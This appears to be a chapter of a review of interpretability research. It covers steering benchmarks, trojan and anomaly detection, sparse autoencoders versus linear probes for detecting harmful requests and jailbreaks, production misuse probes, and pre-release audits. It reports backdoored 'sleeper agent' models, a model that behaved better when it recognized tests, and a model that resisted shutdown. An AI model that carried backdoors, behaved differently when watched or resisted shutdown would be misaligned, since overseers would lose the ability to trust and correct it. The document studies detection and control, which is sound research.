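AxBench measured damage only to fluency and instruction following. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and also measured knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to attempts to bypass safety training.

By then, some steering methods beat prompting on AxBench's own score. One was A-PSR, a version of a method from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) that trains steering to imitate the effect of a prompt and varies its strength from word to word. The table shows part of the results for the smaller model. The first three columns show changes from the unsteered model, on scales from 0 to 2. The last shows how much of the overall improvement remained when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English.

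| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss in relevance to the instruction | Loss in fluency | Improvement kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

A-PSR expressed the concept more strongly than prompting but followed the instruction much less closely. Yang and colleagues averaged eleven kinds of side effect and found that, in both models, no steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without also doing more damage. The average gives every side effect equal weight, but the methods ranked differently on different side effects, so an engineer who cares mainly about mathematics, for example, might reach a different conclusion.

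Methods that train the intervention generally balanced benefits and side effects better than those that take a direction straight from the model's activations or from a sparse autoencoder. Steering also has the advantage over prompting that an engineer can adjust its strength. Someone who needs a very strong effect and can tolerate less relevant answers might still prefer A-PSR to a prompt.

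## Experiments in detecting anomalous models and inputs

Engineers can edit or steer a model to fix a fault only after they notice it. Before using a model, they may want to check whether it is abnormal. Once it is running, they may want an alert when it processes an input in an unusual way. The second task is easier because the input that causes the trouble is available. Neither task requires explaining the fault, so interpretability tools have to compete with simple statistics at both.

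### Twelve normal networks and 24 abnormal ones

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested whether visualizations can reveal that an image classifier is abnormal. As a standard of comparison, they trained 12 normal copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random numbers used in training. They also gathered 24 abnormal versions from seven families:

- three trained on pictures with added noise;
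- six trained on pictures that had been altered to fool them;
- one trained on pictures with unusual textures, which made it rely more on shapes;
- four trained with the number of the correct class printed in the corner of 10% to 100% of the pictures;
- six with trojans;
- three that had never seen a particular class, such as backpacks;
- one trained on pictures with blurred faces.

Denain and Steinhardt called the first three families stark anomalies because most of these networks did noticeably worse on ordinary test pictures. They called the other four subtle because their faults mainly affect unusual pictures or a few classes.

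They tried four saliency methods and a form of feature visualization called caricatures. A caricature is a synthesized version of a photograph that exaggerates whatever a chosen layer detects in it.

For each photograph, they compared the visualization from the suspect network with those from the 12 normal ones:

anomaly score = average distance from the suspect's visualization to the normal ones ÷ average distance among the normal ones

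The distance measures how different two pictures look and agrees fairly well with human judgments. Suppose, using invented numbers and only three normal networks, that the distances among the normal networks' heatmaps are 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24, an average of 0.22. If the suspect's heatmap is 0.30, 0.33 and 0.36 away from them, an average of 0.33, its score is 0.33 ÷ 0.22 = 1.5. A score well above 1 means the suspect's heatmap differs from the normal ones more than they differ from one another.

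Denain and Steinhardt averaged each network's scores over 50 photographs. They counted a network as detected if its average was higher than that of every normal network. The table shows how many networks each method detected.

| Method | Stark anomalies (10) | Trojans (6) | Printed class number (4) | Missing class (3) | Blurred faces (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
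| Integrated gradients | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GradCAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided GradCAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The methods detected nearly all the stark anomalies, but none detected a missing class or the blurred faces. Their success with trojans ranged from 17% for integrated gradients to 100% for caricatures. No method was best for every kind of fault, so an engineer would have to know which kind to expect before choosing one.

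Using a different distance measure also changed some of these figures, but not the overall pattern. With that measure, Guided Backpropagation detected one trojaned network instead of four, but it also detected one of the three networks with a missing class.

The study didn't compare the visualizations with a simpler method. Judging by its descriptions of the networks, an ordinary accuracy test would reveal most of the stark anomalies. A network trained without images of backpacks misclassifies every backpack, so an engineer who broke down her test results by class would find that fault too. She would still miss the trojans, which lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. Caricatures would have an advantage there if she had a set of normal networks to compare with.

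Denain and Steinhardt designed the test to be easy, so they put more weight on the failures than on the successes. Real models differ in much more than their random seeds, which would make an abnormal one harder to pick out. Half of the trojans were also unusually blatant, with the trigger in 30% to 50% of the training data.

### Recognizing the affected pictures

Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the anomaly score was higher for pictures that set off a fault. For each subtle anomaly, they took 40 ordinary pictures and 40 affected ones, such as pictures with a trojan's trigger added. They compared the scores using AUROC, the measure used in the Trojan Detection Challenge. Here, AUROC is the probability that a random affected picture scores higher than a random ordinary one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect detector).

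All four saliency methods did very well on trojans, with AUROCs from 0.94 to 1, and fairly well on blurred faces, with AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.87. Most of the caricatures did little better than chance on trojans, although those from the last layer tested reached 0.69 to 0.93. For missing classes, only two of 33 results were above 0.7. Across all anomalies and methods, more than half of the results were between 0.4 and 0.6, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

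Integrated gradients recognized pictures with a trigger almost perfectly but detected only one of the six trojaned networks. This is probably because the test on networks used ordinary photographs, which contain no trigger for a heatmap to highlight. An engineer who doesn't already have a picture with the trigger therefore can't count on the near-perfect result.

The success with trojans can be reconciled with the test by Casper and colleagues, in which most saliency methods barely matched an edge detector, because the two tests measured different things. Denain and Steinhardt tested only whether the trigger made a network's heatmap differ, in any way and in any part of the picture, from the heatmaps that normal networks gave for the same picture. Casper's group had no normal networks for comparison and gave credit only if the heatmap matched the trigger's position pixel by pixel.

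An edge detector can do well on Casper's test because a patch pasted into a photograph contains edges, but it would be useless on Denain and Steinhardt's test because it would give the same result for a normal network as for a trojaned one. Casper's group also altered a far smaller share of the training pictures to create its trojans. A saliency method can therefore pass one test and fail the other without either result being wrong. Neither result shows that a person looking at a single heatmap would find the trigger.

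### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Paul Christiano took up a more general version of this problem in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was looking for a theoretical solution that would work even in the worst case. Christiano imagined a diamond in a vault, a set of cameras, and a model that is excellent at predicting what the cameras will show. The model might predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there or because a thief will have swapped it for a fake, and the prediction alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

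His proposed solution has three steps:

1. Collect situations in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's weights, for why it predicts the diamond's appearance in those situations.
3. When the model makes the same prediction for a new input, check whether the same explanation still applies. If it doesn't, raise an alarm.

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing inside a model, whereas an ordinary anomaly detector looks for unusual inputs. These don't always occur together, since a model may process a strange input normally or an ordinary-looking one abnormally. The approach resembles mechanistic interpretability, but people don't have to understand the explanation of the model's behavior if a program can check whether it applies. Christiano hoped that the approach could catch a model that gave honest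 answers in training only because this served its goals, and later began to deceive people.

ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation, though it was working on one and considered causal scrubbing another candidate. Christiano also thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible. For experiments, he recommended starting with the task of detecting inputs that trigger a trojan, which he had first seen in Denain and Steinhardt's study and another paper. He expected this to be far easier than finding a trojan without seeing its trigger, as participants in the Trojan Detection Challenge had to do. He also thought tasks like this could show whether mechanistic interpretability was making progress.

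### Alice and Bob

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, ran some of the main experiments. Its researchers fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when a question mentioned Alice and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it mentioned Bob. One question was whether the named person thinks a certain city has more than a certain number of inhabitants. The researchers trained a detector only on questions about Alice, then tested whether it could flag when the model was answering as Bob.

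According to EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, a simple detector did this very well at first, with an average AUROC of 0.95. But it could have succeeded just by detecting that the name "Alice" was missing. The researchers therefore introduced 16 names for each character and tested the detectors on names and questions not used in training. The test questions were also harder than the training questions. Detection became much less reliable on several datasets.

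The main baseline was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's activations are from their usual average:

distance = √((x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m))

Here x is the new activations, m is the average over the trusted questions, and S records how much the activations normally vary and which ones vary together. Suppose one activation typically varies by 2 and another, independently, by 0.1. A change of 1 in the first adds little to the distance, but the same change in the second adds a great deal. The calculation does not show what either activation means.

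The more mechanistic detectors estimated how much disabling each attention head would change the model's answer. If Alice's answers depend on some heads and Bob's on others, these estimates should reveal the switch. The table shows average AUROCs from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025). Two of the detectors in the table score an input by how isolated it is from similar trusted inputs, rather than by its distance from the average.

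| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, isolation | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Effects of disabling heads, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Effects of disabling heads, isolation | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Number of sparse-autoencoder features never active on trusted questions | not reported | 0.737 |

The mechanistic detectors did slightly better on Mistral and worse on Llama. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reported that none of the group's new methods consistently outperformed baselines that use only activations.

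The mechanistic detectors caught some anomalies that the baselines missed. With Mistral, on a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, scoring the effects of disabling attention heads by isolation gave an AUROC of 0.957. The same score applied to activations gave 0.513, about the same as guessing. But an engineer would not know in advance when to prefer the mechanistic detector, and simply combining the two kinds of information did not improve average performance.

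The sparse autoencoder added almost nothing beyond the Mahalanobis distance. The two detectors succeeded and failed on the same datasets and layers, with a correlation of 0.99 between their results.

All the detectors had trouble with Llama, though they still did well on arithmetic, where the best reached an AUROC of 1 on every dataset. On questions about city populations, the best AUROC fell from 0.987 with Mistral to 0.581 with Llama. Llama had learned Bob's habits less strongly, which explains some of the difference. On three datasets it had not properly learned them, so there was little to detect. But it had learned them for city populations, and the detectors still failed. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concluded that a model could develop abnormal behavior of practical importance without these methods reliably detecting it, and the group gave the work a lower priority.

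The experiments count against the hope that rough mechanistic analysis would already work better than a simple distance measure. They don't refute Christiano's proposal, because none of the detectors contained an explanation of the model's normal behavior. The detectors only checked whether the model's activations, or the estimated effects of its heads, were statistically unusual. Johnston and colleagues thought the detectors might be useful where little is at stake, but warned that the tasks were artificial and that performance elsewhere could fall to chance.

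### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

An engineer who knows what to look for can train a detector on labelled examples. The detector is usually a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activations. Researchers had a plausible reason to expect a probe to work better on a sparse autoencoder's features. If each feature has one meaning, a probe that uses only a few relevant features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training examples.

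*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes trained on sparse autoencoder features with classifiers trained on raw activations. It used 113 datasets and mainly the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The tasks included deciding whether a headline had appeared on the front page, whether a place was in Manhattan, and whether a sentence was grammatical. The autoencoder probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines were an ordinary linear probe and four other standard classifiers.

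An autoencoder might do best on some of 113 datasets by luck, so the researchers imagined an engineer who tries every available method on validation data and keeps the best one. They measured her choice on separate test data, with and without the autoencoder among her options. With plenty of balanced data, she chose the autoencoder on 14 of the 113 datasets, and having it as an option made her average test result slightly worse.

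The researchers then looked for harder conditions in which the autoencoder might help. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples, and made one class as rare as 5%. Adding the autoencoder did not improve the average result in either case. They also randomly mislabeled up to half of the training examples and, in a separate test, changed the test data so that it no longer resembled the training data. Validation data would mislead the imaginary engineer in these two conditions, so they compared one autoencoder probe directly with the ordinary linear probe, which did better on average in both.

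One feature, labelled "mentions of living rooms", identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. The feature did not respond to the French phrase at all, so it had detected an English expression rather than the concept its label suggests.

An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes. Kantamneni's group suspected that the study's baseline was too weak, because the study used information from every word of a text in a way that suited autoencoder features but not raw activations. In the group's own tests, autoencoder probes that used only the last word beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the probes used every word, but fell to 8.7% when the baseline also had a suitable way of using every word.

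*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes a recurring pattern in which promising results for autoencoders disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline, even though they had wanted the autoencoders to do better. This supports the critics' complaint about missing baselines, since several of these results would have looked like successes if the team had stopped earlier.

The autoencoder did help the researchers find faults in the datasets. In one collection of human and AI-written texts, a feature that responded mainly to punctuation was surprisingly good at telling the two kinds apart, because the AI-written texts ended in a period more often. But the researchers could also discover this fault with the linear probe, by running it on a large body of ordinary text and seeing that it responded most strongly to punctuation.

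### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results on a task with clearer practical value, detecting whether a user's request to a chatbot is harmful. The training set had 4,046 examples. Some of the harmful requests contained jailbreaks, text added to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless requests quoted a harmful one but asked only how many words it had.

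The most important test used 3,850 examples from different sources, with jailbreaks and harmless disguises that the probes had not seen in training. A linear probe classified even these almost perfectly. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training data. A probe that used about 20 features did well on examples like those in training, but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, where the researchers had expected it to have an advantage. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

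The researchers offered several explanations. The model might not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the autoencoder could be working properly while the linear probe picks up a mixture of many concepts. Or the model might have such a concept that the autoencoder failed to learn. They also found that the autoencoder discards relevant information. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the model's activations did worse on unfamiliar examples than one trained on the original activations.

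The comparison slightly understated the autoencoder's usefulness, because it had also helped the researchers clean up the data. One of its features appeared to respond to question marks, which led them to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. A linear probe trained on the uncleaned data might have learned to treat a question mark as a sign of harmlessness. The researchers thought they could probably have found the problem another way, given more time. They found the result disappointing but not decisive by itself. Together with other failures, including the poor steering results in AxBench, it contributed to the team's decision to give autoencoders a lower priority.

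Marks, an interpretability researcher, disagreed with the DeepMind researchers' interpretation in an online exchange. He argued that even an autoencoder that split a model's activations perfectly into understandable features might not produce better probes. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts, which there had never been a strong reason to expect. The DeepMind researchers partly agreed, writing that they were no longer sure that even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. That makes the result weaker evidence about whether autoencoders find real concepts, but the linear probe is still the better tool for an engineer who needs to detect harmful requests.

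A later experiment tested more directly whether sparse autoencoders find real concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used artificial data whose true features they knew, and found that autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Features in a language model may be easier or harder to recover than artificial ones, but the result makes it more plausible that the autoencoders in the 2025 comparisons missed concepts that the models represented.

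### Whether a linear probe counts as interpretability

Whether these comparisons support the critique depends on whether a linear probe counts as an interpretability tool. If it does, one interpretability tool beat another, and the field has produced something effective that takes little compute. If it doesn't, an elaborate interpretability tool lost to a simple baseline, as the critics would predict.

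Marks thought that using a probe counts as interpretability when someone studies the direction it finds in the model's activations to learn about the model. Someone who uses only the probe's output is using an ordinary classifier. By that test, the DeepMind probe was a baseline outside interpretability. Kantamneni's group used one of its probes in both ways, first to classify texts and then to find out that the probe was responding to punctuation.

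Räuker and colleagues' definition leads to much the same answer, because the label "harmful" describes the user's request and gives little information about the model's computation. A good detector is also not necessarily useful for control, since directions taken from probes steered models poorly in AxBench.

There is also a case for counting probes as interpretability tools, because they work only with access to a model's internals and interpretability researchers did much to develop and study them. Smith and colleagues expected that developers could already use linear probes to monitor models for unsafe behavior with little compute. Excluding probes for being too simple would leave out the field's most practical method, and it would be odd to then call the field useless for engineers.

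However, the success of probes is poor evidence for the more ambitious parts of interpretability. Researchers were already training probes in 2016, and training one takes labelled examples but doesn't require finding circuits or understandable features. Both 2025 studies also compared different ways of reading activations, so they don't show that a probe is better than a classifier that reads only the user's words. An engineer would want that comparison before deciding whether to look inside the model.

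Probes also need suitable labels. Marks expected interpretability to be most valuable where nobody can collect examples that isolate the unwanted behavior. For instance, a model might tell people what they already believe instead of what it has concluded, and the two behaviors could produce the same answers on all the available data. He and his colleagues had used autoencoder features to stop a classifier from relying on gender, without any examples labelled by gender. He later acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the task had been easier than he thought. Another participant doubted that the problem would arise often, because developers could put the same effort into creating the missing examples.

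## Practical uses that defenders pointed to

When critics claimed that interpretability gave engineers no practical help, defenders pointed to particular cases. To judge a case, it helps to ask what someone did with the tool, whether that required understanding a mechanism, whether anyone compared the tool with a simple alternative, and whether anyone used it outside research.

Before 2024, critics themselves supplied many of the examples. Besides Casper's six achievements, a researcher who co-wrote the survey by Räuker and colleagues listed 13 papers as examples of useful work. In nine of them, researchers constructed inputs that fool a network, in two they adjusted a network by hand, and in two they reverse-engineered part of one. The list included a warning that the reverse engineering probably wouldn't scale beyond toy problems.

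Defenders often claimed few existing practical uses. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, commenting on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* in August 2023, mostly described uses he hoped for. The one existing use he gave came from Redwood Research's injury classifier, where highlighting influential words had helped people find mistakes. A month later, in a debate published as *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq agreed with Segerie that the field had basically no practical use yet.

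### A baseball that turns a whale into a shark

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), one of the 13 papers on the list, Shan Carter and colleagues mapped what an image classifier detects. They ran a million photographs through the classifier, recorded activations from one layer, and arranged these so that similar ones lay close together. Then they divided the map into cells and synthesized a picture for the average activation in each cell. An atlas shows common combinations of neurons, whereas ordinary feature visualization usually shows what activates one neuron.

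In the part of the atlas that favored the answer "great white shark", one picture looked like a baseball, perhaps because red stitching resembles a shark's teeth and gums. The researchers pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the classifier changed its answer to "great white shark".

This prediction about a new input was correct, as Casper's standard requires, and nobody had to trace a circuit to make it. But the researchers didn't compare the atlas with a program that searches for such patches directly. Casper's group later built one, SNAFUE, which found hundreds of working patches without anyone studying an atlas. The atlas does let people see why the attack works, which could help them choose better training images, but there is no sign that engineers have used atlases this way.

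Two other cases involved changing the network. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), whose paper was on Casper's list, scored each neuron by how much a classifier's performance changed, on average, when they added that neuron to random subsets of the others. Removing the neurons with the worst scores made a face classifier less biased. The scores measure each neuron's contribution without explaining what it does, and the researchers didn't test the obvious alternative of retraining on more representative photographs. The other case was ROME, a method for editing facts stored in a model. It beat several baselines, although tracing where a model stored a fact turned out to be a poor way to choose where to edit it.

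### Latent knowledge without labels

Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to read from a language model's activations whether a statement is true, without giving the probe any labelled examples. The work appealed to safety researchers because a model might give a false answer while its activations still represented the true one. Segerie reviewed it in an appendix to *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* as one of the impressive papers Casper had listed.

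The method has three steps:

1. Turn each question into a pair of texts, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and record the model's activations on both.
2. Subtract the average activation of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and do the same for the "no" texts, so that the probe can't just detect which word is there.
3. Train a probe that gives each text a probability p of being true, and make this quantity as small as possible:

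(p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first part is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1, as they should for contradictory answers. The second is small when the probe gives one of the answers a low probability. If the probe gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no", the total is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the total is 0.25.

This work compared the probe with a simple alternative, asking the model directly. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was more accurate by a modest margin, about four percentage points on average. It also stayed accurate when a prompt encouraged the model to give wrong answers.

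Contrast-consistent search didn't hold up well as a way to find knowledge in a model. Its formula has no term for truth, and many other features of a text fit it equally well. *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed this by adding a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed", to film reviews. The probe was supposed to separate positive reviews from negative ones, but it often separated the two words instead. When the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe often picked up her opinion. An engineer using the method on a new model would have no reliable way of knowing which feature the probe had found.

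Probes have done better when their makers specify what to look for. In 2024, Anthropic tested some on "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. The researchers recorded a model's activations on "yes" and "no" answers to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and used the difference as a detector. It separated harmful from harmless behavior almost perfectly, although the researchers had built it without using the trigger. Segerie wrote in his later review that these results had surprised him, but he wanted to know whether the probe would also work on a model that had not been trained to be harmful.

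### Steering and chess

In 2023 several groups published ways to steer language models. Activation addition takes the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting words, such as "Love" and "Hate", and adds it to the model's activations as it writes. Inference-time intervention, the truthfulness experiment that Wang and Veitch later re-examined, raised the chatbot Alpaca's score on a test of truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1%. In online debates that year about whether interpretability research was worth publishing, participants cited both methods as examples of such research leading to new ways to control models.

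Neither method depends on a circuit, but inference-time intervention grew out of more basic research. In that research, some of the same people had trained a network on moves from the board game Othello and found that its activations represented the state of the board. Later comparisons showed that a prompt usually has a stronger effect and does less damage.

Some companies tried to use steering commercially. In a review, Segerie mentions a steering product for Llama 3 from Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability tools, and work by Sieve, a group that used a sparse autoencoder to stop a model from writing a certain kind of code for a company called Benchify. Benchify's prompts often exceeded 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and at that length even leading models tended not to follow instructions. Sieve reported that its method had almost no effect on unrelated prompts and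 beat the alternatives it tried. Segerie found Sieve's work interesting but thought it might still be a toy example.

Schut, Kim and colleagues' chess study, released in October 2023, won over some critics. The researchers looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that distinguished the moves it chose from worse alternatives. They kept only directions that could help train a weaker version of the program and that did not appear to come from human play. They then showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated the concept each direction represented, and the grandmasters solved more problems of the same kind afterwards than before.

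Casper called this perhaps the most impressive interpretability research to date, partly because it would have been hard to achieve another way. In July 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told podcast host Rob Wiblin that it was one of his two favorite successes. He added that it had taken a lot of effort, that chess was an easier case than most, and that he knew of no other example of people extracting superhuman knowledge from a model.

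The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much the grandmasters would have learned by studying AlphaZero's games in the usual way. It also didn't reconstruct how AlphaZero computes its moves. Segerie described it as a detailed analysis of behavior, guided by some analysis of the activations.

### Architectures inspired by induction heads

The example most clearly linked to circuits is one that many people first discussed as a danger. In a standard transformer, the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length quadruples the computation. Designs called state space models need less computation on long texts, but early ones were bad at the task induction heads perform, recalling which item had followed another earlier in the text.

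In late 2022, researchers designing a model called H3 used Anthropic's research on induction heads to identify what their architecture was missing, and added a way to compare the current word with earlier ones. The computation in H3's new layers grows only slightly faster than the length of the text, and a small version predicted text nearly as well as a standard transformer. The paper on Hyena, which built on H3, also credited mechanistic research, as did the paper on Mamba (2023). Mamba's designers tested it on an induction task and found that it worked on much longer sequences than those used in training.

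In early 2023, Nanda told Filan he worried that interpretability might have produced an important insight that made AI more powerful. He named S4, but his description fits H3, a newer model. Segerie used the same point to argue against the field. By 2025, Potts was presenting H3 and a later design, BASED, as achievements that critics had overlooked.

Understanding a mechanism helped here, because the designers learned from it what a replacement for attention had to do. Someone could also have noticed the weakness by testing the models on recall, as Segerie argued about induction heads in general. H3 didn't become a leading architecture. Mamba's layers have reached commercial products, such as AI21 Labs' Jamba in 2024, but those layers also draw on many other ideas.

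Potts gives two more examples from computer vision of people improving a network after looking inside it. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) visualized the early layers of the leading image classifier of the time and saw that the first layer was missing some patterns and distorting others. They made its filters smaller and spaced them more closely, which reduced the error rate from about 18% to 16.5%. Zeiler founded an image-recognition company, Clarifai, the same year.

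The other example concerns vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches. In 2023, researchers at Meta noticed strange bright spots in the networks' attention maps, often on empty background. The networks were apparently using unimportant patches to store information about the whole picture. The researchers added a few blank "register" tokens for this purpose, and the spots disappeared. Performance also improved on some tasks, such as finding objects without labels. Meta has since included registers in DINOv3, a family of image models it released for general use.

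### How the tally depends on the definition

The table applies the four questions to all nine cases. The last three columns give the answers for the second, third and fourth questions.

| What people did | Who cited it as useful | Did it need a mechanism? | Simple comparison? | Use outside research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed attacks from an activation atlas | An author of the 2022 survey | No | No | None known |
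| Removed biased or fragile neurons | Casper | No | Not with retraining on better data | None known |
| Edited facts | An author of the 2022 survey | Partly | Yes, but with weak baselines | None known |
| Read latent knowledge without labels | Casper | No | Yes, with asking the model | None known |
| Steered models (2023 methods) | Participants in online debates | No | Yes, and prompting usually did better | Some commercial products |
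| Taught AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters | Casper and Nanda, after 2023 | No | No | Only the four grandmasters |
| Designed architectures using induction heads | Potts, in 2025 | Yes | Yes, with standard transformers | Indirectly |
| Redesigned an image classifier | Potts, in 2025 | Partly | Yes, with the earlier design | Probably |
| Added registers to vision transformers | Potts, in 2025 | Partly | Yes, with the same networks without registers | Yes |

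All nine cases count as interpretability if the word covers any research that describes a model's internals. If it covers only research on causal mechanisms, the architectures inspired by induction heads clearly qualify and three others partly do. Wiegreffe (2024) calls these the broad and narrow technical definitions of mechanistic interpretability. She also describes two cultural definitions, one covering anything the mechanistic interpretability community produces and the other covering all interpretability research, especially on language models. The atlas could count under the first cultural definition because Chris Olah worked on it, but the 2013 classifier could not because it predates the community.

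People on both sides moved between these meanings. Casper told Filan that researchers, himself included, used such terms to mean whatever they wanted. The two sides disagreed less when they separated the meanings. In the December 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a defender accepted that the mechanistic branch was not yet useful for outside tasks, and the skeptic was excited about other ways of using a model's internals. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the same distinction in his comments on Segerie's post. He thought that work on neurons and circuits would have to succeed very ambitiously to be useful, while methods that start from a model's overall behavior and work down had a clearer path to being useful.

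The cases refute the claim that looking inside networks had never helped an engineer. The two vision examples are particularly good because the researchers saw a fault, fixed it and measured the improvement. But most of the nine are at best weakly connected to safety, and none involved finding a dangerous flaw in a model already in use.

The examples defenders cited also don't show how often such attempts succeed. If fifty teams visualized a network to improve it and two succeeded, those two would publish and the other forty-eight would probably try something else. An engineer deciding whether to spend a week on a tool needs to know about all fifty. The guide that accompanies the paper by Orgad and colleagues rates interpretability research by how specific an action it proposes and whether anyone has tested that action, and it places most existing work low on both scales.

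### Probes in products

The strongest evidence since 2024 comes from companies that run large models. Nanda told Wiblin that anything used to monitor every conversation has to be cheap, because a monitor that doubled the cost of running Gemini, Google's main model, would double the budget. A linear probe adds very little to the cost because it reads activations the model has already computed.

Nanda also explained why probes had detected harmful requests so well in his team's experiments. A jailbreak often stops a model from refusing a request without stopping it from detecting that the request is harmful, so a probe that reads activations from an earlier layer can still pick up the harm. But in mid-2025 he warned that few people had yet had a chance to attack such probes, so nobody knew how well they would work in real use.

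*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), by Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports that their findings informed the deployment of probes to detect misuse in versions of Gemini that the public uses. Probes trained on short texts often failed on very long ones, where a few harmful words can get lost among thousands of harmless ones. The researchers designed new kinds of probe to handle long texts and trained them on more varied data.

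Defenders also pointed to a comparison missing from the 2025 studies, between probes and a language model that reads the text and judges whether it is harmful. Combining the two gave the best results for the money. The probe handled the clear cases, and the more expensive language model examined only the uncertain ones.

Anthropic has also used probes to block requests for help with weapons and similar dangers. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues at the company reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that they had combined probes with separate classifiers. The system needed about one-fortieth of the compute of an earlier design that ran a full classifier on every exchange, and it refused only 0.05% of real users' traffic. People spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it announced six new probes for detecting misuse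 in cybersecurity.

In 2023, Segerie could say that leading products made no use of a model's internals. By 2026 that was no longer true. These probes compared well with a reasonable alternative and reached users. But neither Kramár's group nor Cunningham's needed to know how a model computes that a request is harmful.

Sparse autoencoders have less support of this kind. In a talk to engineers, Bissell, who works at Goodfire, said the Japanese company Rakuten uses Goodfire's tools to detect personal information in several languages. He contrasted this with the cost of having a second language model check every message. This is a real commercial use, but the account comes from the company selling the tools, and Bissell would have been unlikely to mention a customer who had tried them and given up.

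### Audits before release

Nanda's other favorite success was Anthropic's auditing game, in which teams searched for a model's hidden objective. He said that a team with a sparse autoencoder won so quickly that its one member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. Those colleagues had to form a separate team, which did less well with the same tool. This suggests that the tool can be very effective, but the difference between the teams also shows that results depend heavily on who uses it.

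Anthropic began using similar methods on models it was about to release. Its September 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a problem with ordinary safety tests. The model often recognized that it was being tested and sometimes remarked on it, so its good behavior might not carry over to real use. The researchers compared the model's activations at different stages of training and found that features related to fake or suspicious content had become much more active on their tests. When they suppressed these features and repeated the tests, the model misbehaved more often in some of them.

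The researchers could tell from the model's answers that it suspected a test, but not how it would behave without that suspicion. Telling it that the situation was real might have made it more suspicious. Suppressing the features gave them some evidence about this before release, which makes the audit one of the better examples of a task where access to the internals helped. They needed features with roughly accurate labels, but not an explanation of how the model recognizes a test. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda considered this kind of steering useful even if it doesn't count as interpretability.

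Anthropic's reports on later models include more analyses of internal activations. In each report, the company examined its own model and decided what to publish. Outsiders cannot tell how many analyses produced nothing useful, or whether any changed a decision about a release.

Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behavior without examining its internals. Nanda's team investigated a model that seemed to resist being shut down, apparently to preserve itself. They read its written reasoning, changed the wording of its instructions, and concluded that it had been confused about which instruction took priority. When they made clear that allowing the shutdown came first, the model stopped resisting.

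## The defence of interpretability as early basic science

Many defenders of interpretability don't rest their case on practical uses. They see it as a young science, and they think critics are wrong to judge a young science by the tools it has produced so far. Their argument has four steps:

1. The field doesn't yet have settled concepts, methods or standards.
2. Sciences at this stage advance through close study of small, tractable cases.
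3. Nobody can foresee the uses of what such study will discover.
4. So a lack of useful tools today is weak evidence that the research isn't worth doing.

### Why start with small circuits

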